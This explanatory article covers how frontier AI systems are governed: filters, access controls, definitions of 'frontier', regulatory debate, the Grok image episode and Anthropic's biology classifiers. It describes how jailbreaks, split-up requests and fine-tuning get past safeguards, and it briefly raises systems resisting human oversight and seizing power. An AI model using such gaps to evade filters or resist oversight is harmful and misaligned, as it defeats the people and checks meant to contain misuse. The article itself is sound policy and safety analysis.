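# Governing frontier AI systems: the model, its filters and its access controls

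## What a frontier AI system consists of

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable artificial intelligence models of its day, together with the software and rules that surround it. The model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights. The developer sets the weights by training the network on large amounts of data, then stores them in a very large file. ChatGPT from OpenAI, Claude from Anthropic and Gemini from Google are the best-known products built on such models. People use them to write, program and do research, and often let them work through long tasks unattended. Governing such a system means deciding what it may do and who may use it, and enforcing those decisions. Companies do this through technical controls and internal policies, and governments do it through laws and orders.

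In *Why We Need to Think Bigger in AI Policy (Literally)*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage describes frontier systems as state-of-the-art neural networks plus the infrastructure around them, such as filters and access controls. He argues that these systems need especially strong governance. The infrastructure is easiest to see by following one message through a hosted chatbot, which runs on the company's servers.

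### One request, step by step

When a user asks how a certain bacterium resists antibiotics, the servers check the user's account before any neural network processes the question. Brundage mentions rate limits, which cap how much anyone can do with a free "burner" account, and fraud prevention for new accounts. These controls work well against high-volume misuse, such as mass-produced spam. OpenAI explains in *Safety checks*, a guide for outside developers, that it may block an individual user's identifier over suspicious biological or chemical activity, and that the developer's whole organisation can lose access after repeated violations. The block fails if the same person opens another account, and account checks can't reveal what a new customer in good standing intends to ask.

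The next component is the input filter. Most modern filters are classifiers, smaller AI models that sort text into categories such as harmless and dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes two versions. In the simpler one, developers ask an ordinary language model whether the text is harmful. In the more elaborate one, they train a dedicated model for the job. A system can refuse a flagged request or pass it to a less capable model, a step known as a fallback, as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 does with some biology questions. Filters catch requests that look dangerous, but they do much worse when someone splits a dangerous project into innocent-looking steps or spreads it over several accounts. They can also flag harmless requests, an error called a false positive. This could happen with the antibiotics question, which students and doctors have good reason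 to ask.

The question is then combined with the system prompt, which contains instructions that the company writes and the user normally never sees. These instructions can set the chatbot's role and rule out topics, and the company can change them at any time. But the model processes them only as text alongside the user's text, so they constrain the answer only as far as training has taught the model to prioritize the company's instructions over the user's.

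As the model produces its answer piece by piece, its trained tendency to refuse certain requests can stop a dangerous answer even if the input filter missed the question. Jailbreaks are prompts that get past this tendency and other safeguards, often by rewording a forbidden request or embedding it in another context. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites a public competition that gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on recent models from seven companies. Some developers therefore also use probes, which are very simple classifiers, to monitor the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Probes need little computing power and can detect problems that don't appear in the visible text, but developers generally have to retrain them for each new model version.

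If the answer requires a web search or some code, the model works through a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and a plan of work. A scaffold can also add abilities that the model lacks on its own. Controls at this point limit the model's actions. A sandbox restricts its access to files and networks, and a permission rule can make it wait for human approval. If someone has set them up, both limit the damage after other safeguards have failed. OpenAI's Trusted Access programme gives vetted cybersecurity customers a version of the model with fewer safeguards, but OpenAI warns them that the programme does not configure their tools. Customers have to check each proposed action themselves, keep audit logs, and make the process halt when no review is available.

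An output filter examines the answer before the user sees it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describes an image product in which one monitor checks everything that goes into the image generator and then the finished picture. Checking the output is useful because a disguised question can still lead to a recognisably dangerous answer, but it cannot show what the answer will be used for. Brundage gives the example of heavy traffic about security flaws in an open-source library, which may come from the library's maintainers, who want to fix the flaws, or from a government agency that wants to exploit them. The text could be the same in both cases.

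The company may then keep a record of the conversation. Anthropic requires users of Fable 5 to accept 30 days of data retention, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Logs let staff find patterns across many conversations that no filter could detect in a single one. However, they don't prevent misuse as it happens, and people with confidential work may reasonably object to having their data kept.

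Finally, human reviewers read some of what the classifiers have flagged. They tend to handle ambiguous cases better than software does, but they are slow and their work intrudes on users' privacy. A review can lead to a suspended account or, in severe cases, a report to the police. Ziosi and colleagues class monitoring more as a means of detection and escalation than as a direct reduction of risk, which seems right because a flag only protects people if someone acts on it.

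### Safeguards inside the weights and around them

The Frontier Model Forum sorts these measures into five categories. Capability limitation and behavioural alignment change the model itself. Detection and intervention covers filters, probes and reviewers, while access control covers accounts, permissions and sandboxes. Supporting ecosystem measures lie outside the system and include sharing threat information and helping to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

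Capability limitation aims to produce a model that lacks dangerous knowledge, mainly by removing documents on topics such as weapons development from the training data. Much of biology and computer security is dual use (useful for both legitimate and harmful ends), so thorough removal would also make the model far less useful to vaccine researchers. A model may also infer the removed knowledge from harmless material, and a user can supply it in the prompt. Ziosi and colleagues find mixed evidence for filtering, which may leave lasting gaps in complex scientific subjects but does little against simpler tendencies such as toxic language.

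Behavioural alignment trains the model not to use its knowledge harmfully. Developers show the model examples of good refusals, then reward the answers that human or AI judges prefer. According to the Forum, these methods change the model's behaviour but not its underlying capability, and further training on as few as several dozen harmful examples can undo their effects.

Engineers in older safety-critical industries would find this arrangement odd. Their standards, which Ziosi and colleagues use as a yardstick, put inherently safe design first, protective devices second and instructions to the user last. AI developers rely heavily on the protective devices. The Forum says this is because measures applied after deployment are easier to implement and assess reliably than experimental methods for removing knowledge from a model. That may well be true, but relying on these measures makes much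 of the product's safety depend on the parts that are easiest to change.

A company can change those parts within hours because it doesn't have to retrain the main model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is dated 9 June, and a changelog entry of 11 June refers to a previous version of the card, which had described the "initial version" of one set of safeguards. In August the company loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. The update helped users with ordinary health questions, but it also made any July assessment of the biology filters outdated. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call this problem "configuration drift", in which a new tool, a relaxed filter threshold or a different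 routing rule can materially change the risk while the weights stay the same.

Safeguards also differ between versions. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers run many variants at once, including some with different guardrails for particular companies or government agencies, so a good result for the flagship product may reveal little about a riskier variant. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* describes safeguards adapted to the capabilities of each of the family's three models, Sol, Terra and Luna. According to NeuralTrust, a security vendor, Sol and Terra gained classifiers that monitor activations and can pause an answer midway while a separate check determines whether to block it.

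If someone steals the weights and runs them on other servers, the outer layers of account checks, filters and logs no longer apply. The trained refusals remain in the copy, but the thief can train them away. Brundage and colleagues count at least two frontier companies that have already had research secrets stolen, so the security of the weights should count as a safeguard, even though users never encounter it. A developer that publishes an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, chooses to give up its own outer layers.

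### From "models" to "systems"

Policy debate took this into account later than engineering did. Much early discussion of AI safety was about whether a given model was safe. In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that safety is not a property of models. Their essay, summarised in the Berkman Klein Center's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), compared building a model that no one can misuse to building a computer that no one can use for bad things. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, granted them several points but argued that some measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting. The reply is more convincing on stolen weights, because only changes to the model itself are copied with them. Narayanan and Kapoor's position is strongest in cases like the open-source library, where the danger depends on facts about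 the user that no training can put into the weights.

Developers' documentation reflects the shift from models to systems. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, note that OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 in 2020 but a "system card" for GPT-4 in 2023, and that Anthropic made the same change between Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7. Google DeepMind kept "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro, although the document also describes safety filtering in the product. Courts have also had to distinguish models from systems. In the Chinese AlienChat case, a court convicted the developers of a chatbot app over obscene output. It placed the fault with them rather than the underlying model because components of their system had elicited the behaviour.

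Sun and colleagues reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 policy and technical documents before proposing their own definitions. They define a model as trained parameters and the architecture needed to run them. A system is one or more models, an interface to the outside world, and the configuration that connects the parts. Under these definitions, the system prompt and any searchable database are outside the model, while small trained add-ons that adjust its weights are part of it. Filters are harder to classify because a classifier used as a filter also has trained parameters. The paper's tables leave open whether a filter can be part of a model, but a later passage treats filters as system components. The simplest reading is that a trained filter is a second, smaller model within the same system.

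A model's boundary is fairly clear, but a system's is much less so, as Brundage shows with OpenAI's o3. When OpenAI announced o3, it published separate test results for each level of "test-time compute", the computing power used to run a model rather than train it. The low-compute and high-compute versions performed differently although the underlying model was identical. OpenAI then first deployed o3 inside Deep Research, a research agent with its own name, safeguards and system card. Brundage imagines a later "Deep Research Max" that uses far more computing power, and asks whether it would be the same system. He considers the answer arbitrary and concludes that outsiders should pay more attention to the company as a whole, an idea that California has since written into law.

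One can accept the example without fully accepting that conclusion. A test result applies to a particular combination of weights, prompt, tools and computing budget. Whoever decides where one system ends and the next begins also decides which changes require a new test, and a company has some incentive to decide that few do. Ziosi and colleagues find little guidance on drawing such boundaries for modular products. Sun and colleagues support a modest remedy in which each provider states in advance, in its documentation, exactly what it counts as its model.

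### What makes a system "frontier"

The meaning of "frontier" is also unsettled. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) collects competing definitions, including the view that "frontier AI" is just hype. Lawmakers still need a test that distinguishes the systems they mean from others.

Many have chosen training computation, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. It is easy to measure, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. Its weakness is that it stands in for capability, which in turn stands in for risk, as *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* puts it, and better algorithms keep loosening the connection. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four ways to reach frontier capability below a computation threshold:

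- fine-tuning a smaller existing model
- reusing components of other models
- expanding a model
- spending more computing power when the model runs

American export controls in the 1990s are an unhappy precedent. They defined a supercomputer by its theoretical speed, and ordinary commercial machines soon exceeded the threshold. The government revised the threshold repeatedly, until theoretical speed itself became an obsolete measure.

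Measured capability is closer to what regulators care about, but good benchmarks for general-purpose systems are hard to build. The results are also available only after training, which is too late for a rule about how to develop a model.

A rule can instead cover developers based on their size, measured by revenue or spending. Companies can predict whether such a rule will cover them, and officials can administer it easily. But a small firm with an efficient method may build a system as capable as a large firm's. Any fixed spending threshold also becomes less effective as computing costs fall.

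Finally, a definition can be relative. Brundage and colleagues count a general-purpose model or system as frontier if its results across a wide range of benchmarks trail the best available by at most a year. This definition keeps up with progress without new legislation, but an unchanged system can leave the category when others move ahead. The number of systems covered therefore depends on the pace of the field and not on how dangerous they are. They expect a slowdown to leave very few systems in scope, though it could equally bring more into scope by giving rivals time to catch up. They also concede that a narrow system, trained for instance on specialised data, could be dangerous in its own area while scoring poorly on general tests, and their definition would miss it.

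## Why stricter rules are proposed for frontier systems than for ordinary software

Developers can release most software without anyone's permission. If a program is faulty, its maker patches it, and people who have lost money can sue. Governments add stricter rules in sensitive settings such as policing or critical infrastructure, but those rules depend on how the software is used. Supporters of frontier regulation want developers to test the most capable systems before release, and restrict them if necessary, regardless of how customers plan to use them.

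*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argued early and at length for stricter rules for frontier systems. The white paper's 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They defined frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Some of them would have preferred to cover any development that pushes at the limits of AI capability, because a regulator could then apply the rules without first judging how dangerous a model is likely to be.

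### Four premises

The argument for stricter rules has four premises: frontier systems can contribute to severe harm, their makers may discover dangerous abilities late, the harm may be irreversible or fall on people who never used the product, and few enough companies build these systems that regulating them is practical.

Brundage points out that people already abuse frontier systems for fraud and cyberattacks. He expects the systems to make novel biological attacks much easier soon, and he thinks that sufficiently capable ones could resist human oversight and seize enormous power, or help someone else seize it. The last two claims have less support, because the biological one was a forecast and the one about power depends on abilities that systems may or may not acquire. Of these harms, fraud is the best supported, but it is also the one existing law handles best. The argument for special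 rules therefore rests mostly on harms for which there is less direct evidence, although the findings that led Anthropic to restrict Claude Mythos Preview to vetted users have made the cyber risk more concrete.

Anderljung and colleagues call the late discovery of a model's abilities the "unexpected capabilities problem". A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Persian, have sometimes appeared suddenly. Other researchers dispute whether these jumps are real. The problem can arise without them, because nobody can test a general-purpose model on every task it might perform, and abilities also surface after release. For example, users found that models solve problems better when told to reason step by step, and developers connected models to search engines and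 calculators.

According to Brundage, the best argument for a system's safety has often been an "inability argument", that the system isn't capable enough to do anything very dangerous. Once models improve enough that this argument fails, safety depends on refusals, filters and access controls. Anderljung and colleagues call the weakness of these measures the "deployment safety problem". Attackers keep finding new ways around them, and developers can't design safeguards against abilities they don't know about.

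The premise about irreversible harm draws on what Anderljung and colleagues call the "proliferation problem". In 2023 a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars to create but very little to run, so far more people could misuse one than could build one. Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. A company can switch off a hosted service, but it can't recall copied weights. Anderljung and colleagues want to regulate development only where the possible harm is so serious that remedies after the fact would be insufficient. A court can order compensation for a customer whose records a faulty program has deleted, but it could do little to remedy a pandemic, which would mostly harm people who had never agreed to the product's terms of service.

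The case for stricter rules also rests on a practical premise, that few developers can build frontier models. If training one takes enormous resources, a regulator can reach nearly all the relevant developers by dealing with a few companies. It can also feasibly regulate the companies as well as their products, as California's SB 53 does. Anderljung and colleagues concede that their scheme partly depends on the number of developers being small, and that they would put more effort into regulating use and defending against attacks if millions of people could build such models. How quickly open-weight models catch up therefore affects whether the rules can work.

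The case for a separate regime depends not only on how severe the harm could be but also on the fact that a frontier developer may release a dangerous model without knowing it. The paper mentions a narrow drug-discovery system that produced over 40,000 candidate molecules, including known chemical weapons, when researchers told it to look for toxic ones. The paper leaves such systems out of its proposal because the makers of a narrow dangerous model intend the harm or can at least foresee it, which makes them easier to hold liable.

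### When a rule should lapse

Brundage writes that "Yesterday's frontier systems quickly become today's mundane tools," but argues that the current frontier always deserves particular attention. Anderljung and colleagues likewise call frontier AI a "dynamic category", and they expect models to leave it as society's defences improve and people understand the risks better. Strict rules should therefore apply to models at the frontier and stop applying once they leave it. A rule that named a model or set a permanent capability threshold would eventually burden thousands of harmless products.

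However, age alone doesn't make a system safe. A model that could help a novice produce a pathogen in 2026 could still do so in 2028, and might be more helpful by then if someone has written a better scaffold for it. A relative definition, such as "within a year of the state of the art", is therefore a reasonable way to decide which systems to examine first, but falling outside it is a poor reason to stop worrying about a system.

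Lifting a rule would also require evidence about what people can do without the system. Anderljung and colleagues count a capability as dangerous only if access to it significantly increases the risk of harm. A regulator could test this by comparing people who have the model with people who have only a search engine. A small difference would be a good reason to relax the rule, provided the testers were skilled and used current tools.

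Once a similar model is free to download, the hosted model adds almost no risk, so restricting it achieves little. That low added risk can be misleading, because the total danger may be greater than before. If so, the rule has become useless because control has failed. Regulators should say this openly when they lift the rule, because governments would then need to spend more on defences such as screening orders for synthetic DNA or patching vulnerable software.

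A year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that a model is safe. For models with inconclusive risk assessments, Anderljung and colleagues suggest careful monitoring for perhaps 12 months, after which a regulator could clear the model if no clear evidence of severe risk had emerged. But a catastrophe with a 5% annual chance would have a 95% chance of not happening in that time. The monitoring would therefore have to look for near misses and new techniques, and the regulator would have to be able to reverse its decision. The paper partly provides for this by recommending a light reassessment about every three months and another before any large update.

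### The case for treating AI as normal technology

The best-known opposition comes from Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that current AI is a normal technology, that it will remain one for the foreseeable future, and that we should treat it as one. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species that may become superintelligent. They still consider AI important, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

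Narayanan and Kapoor base their prediction on the difference between inventing a technology and using it. In his slides, Narayanan calls large language models an invention and an AI code editor an innovation, meaning a product built on the invention. Diffusion comes afterwards, as people adopt the product and adapt their work to it. In safety-critical fields, they expect diffusion to lag decades behind technical capability because institutions and regulations limit its speed, which would give society time to respond with familiar tools. According to the subtitle of their essay *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. If so, there is no obvious point at which special governance should begin.

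This reasoning probably doesn't cover misuse. A hospital has to buy a system, check it and retrain its staff, but a criminal can skip all of that. Slow adoption by careful institutions could even make matters worse if attackers adopt a tool before defenders do. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, oliviahelens agrees that impacts may arrive gradually at first but says it doesn't follow that AI is normal.

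For catastrophic risks, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience as the overarching approach. Resilience means limiting the damage when an attack succeeds, for instance by fixing software flaws quickly or stockpiling protective equipment. These measures work no matter which model, if any, an attacker used, and they would still work after someone had stolen a model's weights.

Supporters of special rules can accept all of this and still ask what happens before the defences are ready. Brundage thinks releasing a model's weights is often reasonable, but he points out that society will sometimes not yet be "pandemic-proof". On this view, a restriction gives society time to become more resilient, and when it should end depends on how far society has got. But defenders need capable systems too. oliviahelens thinks the policy conclusions of *AI as Normal Technology* may be correct for nearly the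 opposite reason: AI is so abnormal that slowing down defensive work would be dangerous. Access programmes for vetted users partly solve this, though they tend to suit large organisations better than volunteers who maintain open-source software.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that drastic interventions designed for a superintelligence that is hard to control will make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. One reason to worry is concentration of power. Anderljung and colleagues admit that licensing could centralise power in the companies that hold licences, that governments could abuse their authority, and that industry could capture its regulators. The concern about capture carries some weight in a paper with several authors from the industry. As remedies, they propose action against abuses of market dominance, public support for wide access to low-risk systems, and institutions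 that limit private influence. However, a government might introduce licensing without ever adopting these remedies. A licensing rule that stops applying to capabilities once they fall behind the frontier offers more direct protection, because smaller companies working with older capabilities would not need a licence. Incumbents would still have an advantage at the frontier.

The burden on research is harder to answer. Anderljung and colleagues accept that openly released models let academics study AI and hold its developers to account, and would withhold only models that might be dangerous. But a safeguard against misuse of biology also affects biologists. Fallbacks dropped sharply after Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filters, which gives some indication of how many requests the stricter setting had diverted. Anderljung and colleagues' main reply is that the rules would cover only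 a small set of systems, which doesn't help a vaccine researcher who needs the best one.

The two sides of this dispute are closer on some measures than they appear. Narayanan and Kapoor make reducing uncertainty a primary goal of policy, alongside resilience, and testing, incident reports and disclosure to regulators all serve that goal. Their 2026 essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* is subtitled "Let's not skip the hard work of AI governance". The main disagreement is about requiring licences and withholding models. The drawbacks of these measures are certain, while the benefits depend on how much a frontier system adds to a dangerous person's abilities.

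### A laboratory test of the biological premise

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how much LLMs help novices with laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a working biology laboratory. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet but not AI tools. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off, so the filters can't explain a weak result. Participants received goals but no protocols, and had to choose the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

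The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Together they resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, although the trial used a virus that laboratories commonly use to carry genes into cells. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference far too small to be meaningful.

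Other results were more favourable to the models. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, and did so about six days earlier. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis they added after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are compatible with slight harm, no effect or a substantial benefit.

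The range is wide because few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw in the internet group, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. The trial is good evidence against a dramatic effect for novices using those models, but it could easily have missed a moderate one, which could still matter if enough people tried to do something catastrophic.

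*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks (2026)* found a much larger effect on computer-based biology problems. Access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, although it made no clear difference on a test of long-form virology questions. The contrast suggests that much of the remaining difficulty is in practical laboratory work. Participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like. The models also often gave them wrong DNA sequences. These findings support Narayanan's point about the gap between a model's abilities in tests and a product's usefulness.

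The trial doesn't measure how much later models would help users. Better models may make fewer sequence errors, users may become more skilled, and automated laboratories may remove some of the manual work. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, and they excluded obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do. Frontier models improved even during the trial, and participants gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August and to Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last week. A careful trial takes months to run and analyse, so its results will usually describe models that developers have already surpassed. Such trials are therefore more useful for deciding when to lift an old restriction than for deciding whether to clear a new release.

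### The Grok images

In the same winter, a much more ordinary capability, image editing, caused harm on a very large scale. Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. Users could reply to a photograph on X and ask Grok's account to alter it, and the account posted the result publicly. In late December 2025, many users began asking it to undress women and children or put them in sexual poses. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini.

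In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million Grok images on X between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. They ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, checked a selection by hand, and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of the total were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, examined a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period and estimated that there were about three million sexualised images of men, women and children.

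The larger number is partly the result of a broad definition that included people in underwear or swimwear, so it is not a count of illegal images. The Center extrapolated its estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children from 101 in its sample, and sampling error alone could move that estimate by about a fifth in either direction. Even the lower estimates are very large. Conger and colleagues compare them with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, which hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

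*Undressed Images Spur Regulators* recounts that an app for undressing women in photographs had appeared by around 2019. Grok made the process easier, free and public, and put it inside a social network that people already used. Internal documents indicate that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to Vergnolle (2026) in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. A pre-release test for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks would not have caught these problems.

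The company also changed the parts around the model. On 8 January X introduced an access control that limited image creation to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* dates a further restriction, a filter, to 14 January. After that, Grok's account on X largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The separate Grok app and website, which these changes did not cover, kept generating sexual images in private.

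Governments responded quickly at first. Indonesia and Malaysia announced blocks on Grok, and Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X in January that could lead to a fine of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. Nine months later, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported that Ofcom was only then moving to decide whether X had broken the law. It also cited findings that Grok still produced sexualised images when users said the subjects had not consented. The European Commission's investigation was still open in December. Vergnolle points out that EU law already required X to assess the risks of its services, yet none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok, and one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

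Slow diffusion looks much less reassuring after this episode, because a new feature on an existing platform went from hundreds of thousands of images to millions within days. But the scandal also weakens the case for concentrating on the frontier, because image editing had become a mundane tool in Brundage's sense and was still harmful. Anderljung and colleagues had already noted in 2023 that someone could use an image model to alter a person's picture for art with consent or for harassment without it. They also wrote that other AI rules should continue to apply where frontier restrictions are unnecessary. Letting a special rule lapse is safe only if those ordinary rules work, and in this case they were slow. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't count against such rules either. According to a review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend recent work, their argument does not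 extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

The EU has since added a rule that applies whether or not a system is at the frontier. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that create sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) explains that providers must build in adequate safeguards, such as abuse detection, before putting a system on the EU market. A day after the ban began, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites.

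## Claude Opus 4: filters against help with biological weapons

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model, with new protections against its use in making biological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) presents this step as a precaution, taken because tests could no longer rule out that the model would give dangerous help. Anthropic did not wait to establish whether the model was capable enough to need the protections.

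The doubt had built up over two releases. The earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet was well below the level of concern but had improved on proxy tasks, which stand in for steps in making a weapon. Opus 4 did clearly better on some of these tasks, and some outside testers told Anthropic that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4, from the same generation, improved more modestly and stayed well short of the threshold. This contrast is good evidence that Opus 4 received extra protection because of its capability. Most of that protection was outside the neural network, in filters, access rules and server security.

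### Thresholds and the safeguards they require

Anthropic was following its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), under which it would not train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below an acceptable level. The policy set capability thresholds and tied each one to a set of required safeguards, which Anthropic calls an AI Safety Level (ASL) standard.

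The threshold that mattered for Opus 4 is whether a model can significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical background to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Below it, the ASL-2 standard includes training the model to refuse dangerous requests and guarding the weights against opportunistic theft. At the threshold, ASL-3 requires safeguards that withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and security against sophisticated non-state attackers. ASL-3 also applies when Anthropic has not yet established that a model is far enough below the threshold, which is why it applied to Opus 4. This clause is probably the most useful part of the rule, because a developer that had to prove danger before acting would often have released the model before it had the proof.

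To protect the weights, Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls. These include requiring two people to approve access to the weights and capping how fast data can leave the servers that hold them. The files are so large that copying them under the cap takes a long time, which gives staff a chance to notice. On 14 May 2025, the same month it released Opus 4, Anthropic revised its policy to remove sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security has to stop, according to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026).

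OpenAI and Google DeepMind have rules of the same general form. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) tracks three areas in which new capabilities could cause severe harm, one of which is biology and chemistry. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk". Under the new version, it would consider releasing a "high risk" model after taking appropriate steps to reduce the danger, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released something similar. The framework is still the basis of OpenAI's approach. In May 2026, the company added a public document explaining how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice (OpenAI, 2026).

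Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1*, published on 17 April 2026, defines "critical capability levels", the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in a particular way. A model reaches the biological level if it could help people with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Alert thresholds are meant to warn the company before a model reaches a critical level. Once a model reaches one, staff must write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal body must accept it before any general release. Version 3.1 also added "tracked" levels for significant but less than severe harm. The outside analyst frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the tracked levels but criticised the framework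 for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

Google DeepMind also considers what other companies have released. If a rival has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, releasing another adds little risk. This reasoning is sound as an estimate of added risk, but if every company follows it, the least careful developer sets the standard for the others.

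Anthropic cited this problem when it rewrote its policy. The new version, announced on 24 February (Anthropic, 2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standard alone, because it thinks a careful developer that paused while others carried on could leave the world less safe. The policy also requires Anthropic to publish Risk Reports and a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments.

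Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The first concerns known weapons and people with basic technical training, much like the 2025 threshold. For models that reach it, Anthropic says it will maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections, including filters at least as robust as the original ones. The second concerns new weapons with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model instead of having to recruit one of the few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic would then apply protections at least as strong as the ASL-3 ones to a wider range of uses.

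Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concluded that honesty about constraints was better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice. GovAI also worried that the new reports still rely largely on self-reporting, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve developers with policies of this kind while version 2.2 was still in force. The rewrite changed little for the biological filters, because Anthropic already had them and kept its promise to maintain them. The weaker commitment matters more for future dangers that nobody yet has a good safeguard against.

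### How Constitutional Classifiers work

The filters on Opus 4 use a method that Sharma, Tong and colleagues had published a few months earlier in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). It begins with a "constitution", a list of rules that describes in ordinary language what the filter should block and what it should allow. Anthropic's shorter account for general readers, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. For Opus 4, the company sorted uses into those that were prohibited, those that were clearly permissible, and those that could be permissible but were related to the threats it had in mind. The permitted categories are essential because a classifier that sees only examples of what to block tends to block too much.

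Next, a language model without refusal training writes many requests in each category, with answers. Other programs translate these examples, paraphrase them or recast them in the style of known jailbreaks, and another model generates new attacks. The developers add harmless questions from contractors. Because the training data comes from the rules, the team can respond to a new threat by editing the rules and generating new examples, without waiting for real attempts at misuse.

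The developers then fine-tune language models on the labelled examples to produce two classifiers. The input classifier assesses the user's whole prompt. The output classifier has a harder job, because chatbots display their answers as they produce them, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, given the part that exists so far:

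p(complete answer is harmful | first k tokens)

Training penalises the classifier for a bad estimate at every value of k, so it learns to recognise a harmful answer early. In use, the system stops an answer as soon as the estimate rises above a set threshold. It can't reverse that decision, so a single mistakenly high estimate cuts off a harmless answer. Sharma and colleagues therefore shifted gradually during training from scoring each estimate separately to scoring the highest estimate so far.

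The filters for Opus 4 at first covered only biological weapons, a much narrower field than Fable 5's classifiers later covered. The biosecurity experts Anthropic consulted thought AI would add most to the danger by helping with long, failure-prone processes over many conversations. Anthropic therefore concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which would let a user get that kind of extended help. It did not design the filters to withhold single, widely available facts, such as the chemical formula of sarin.

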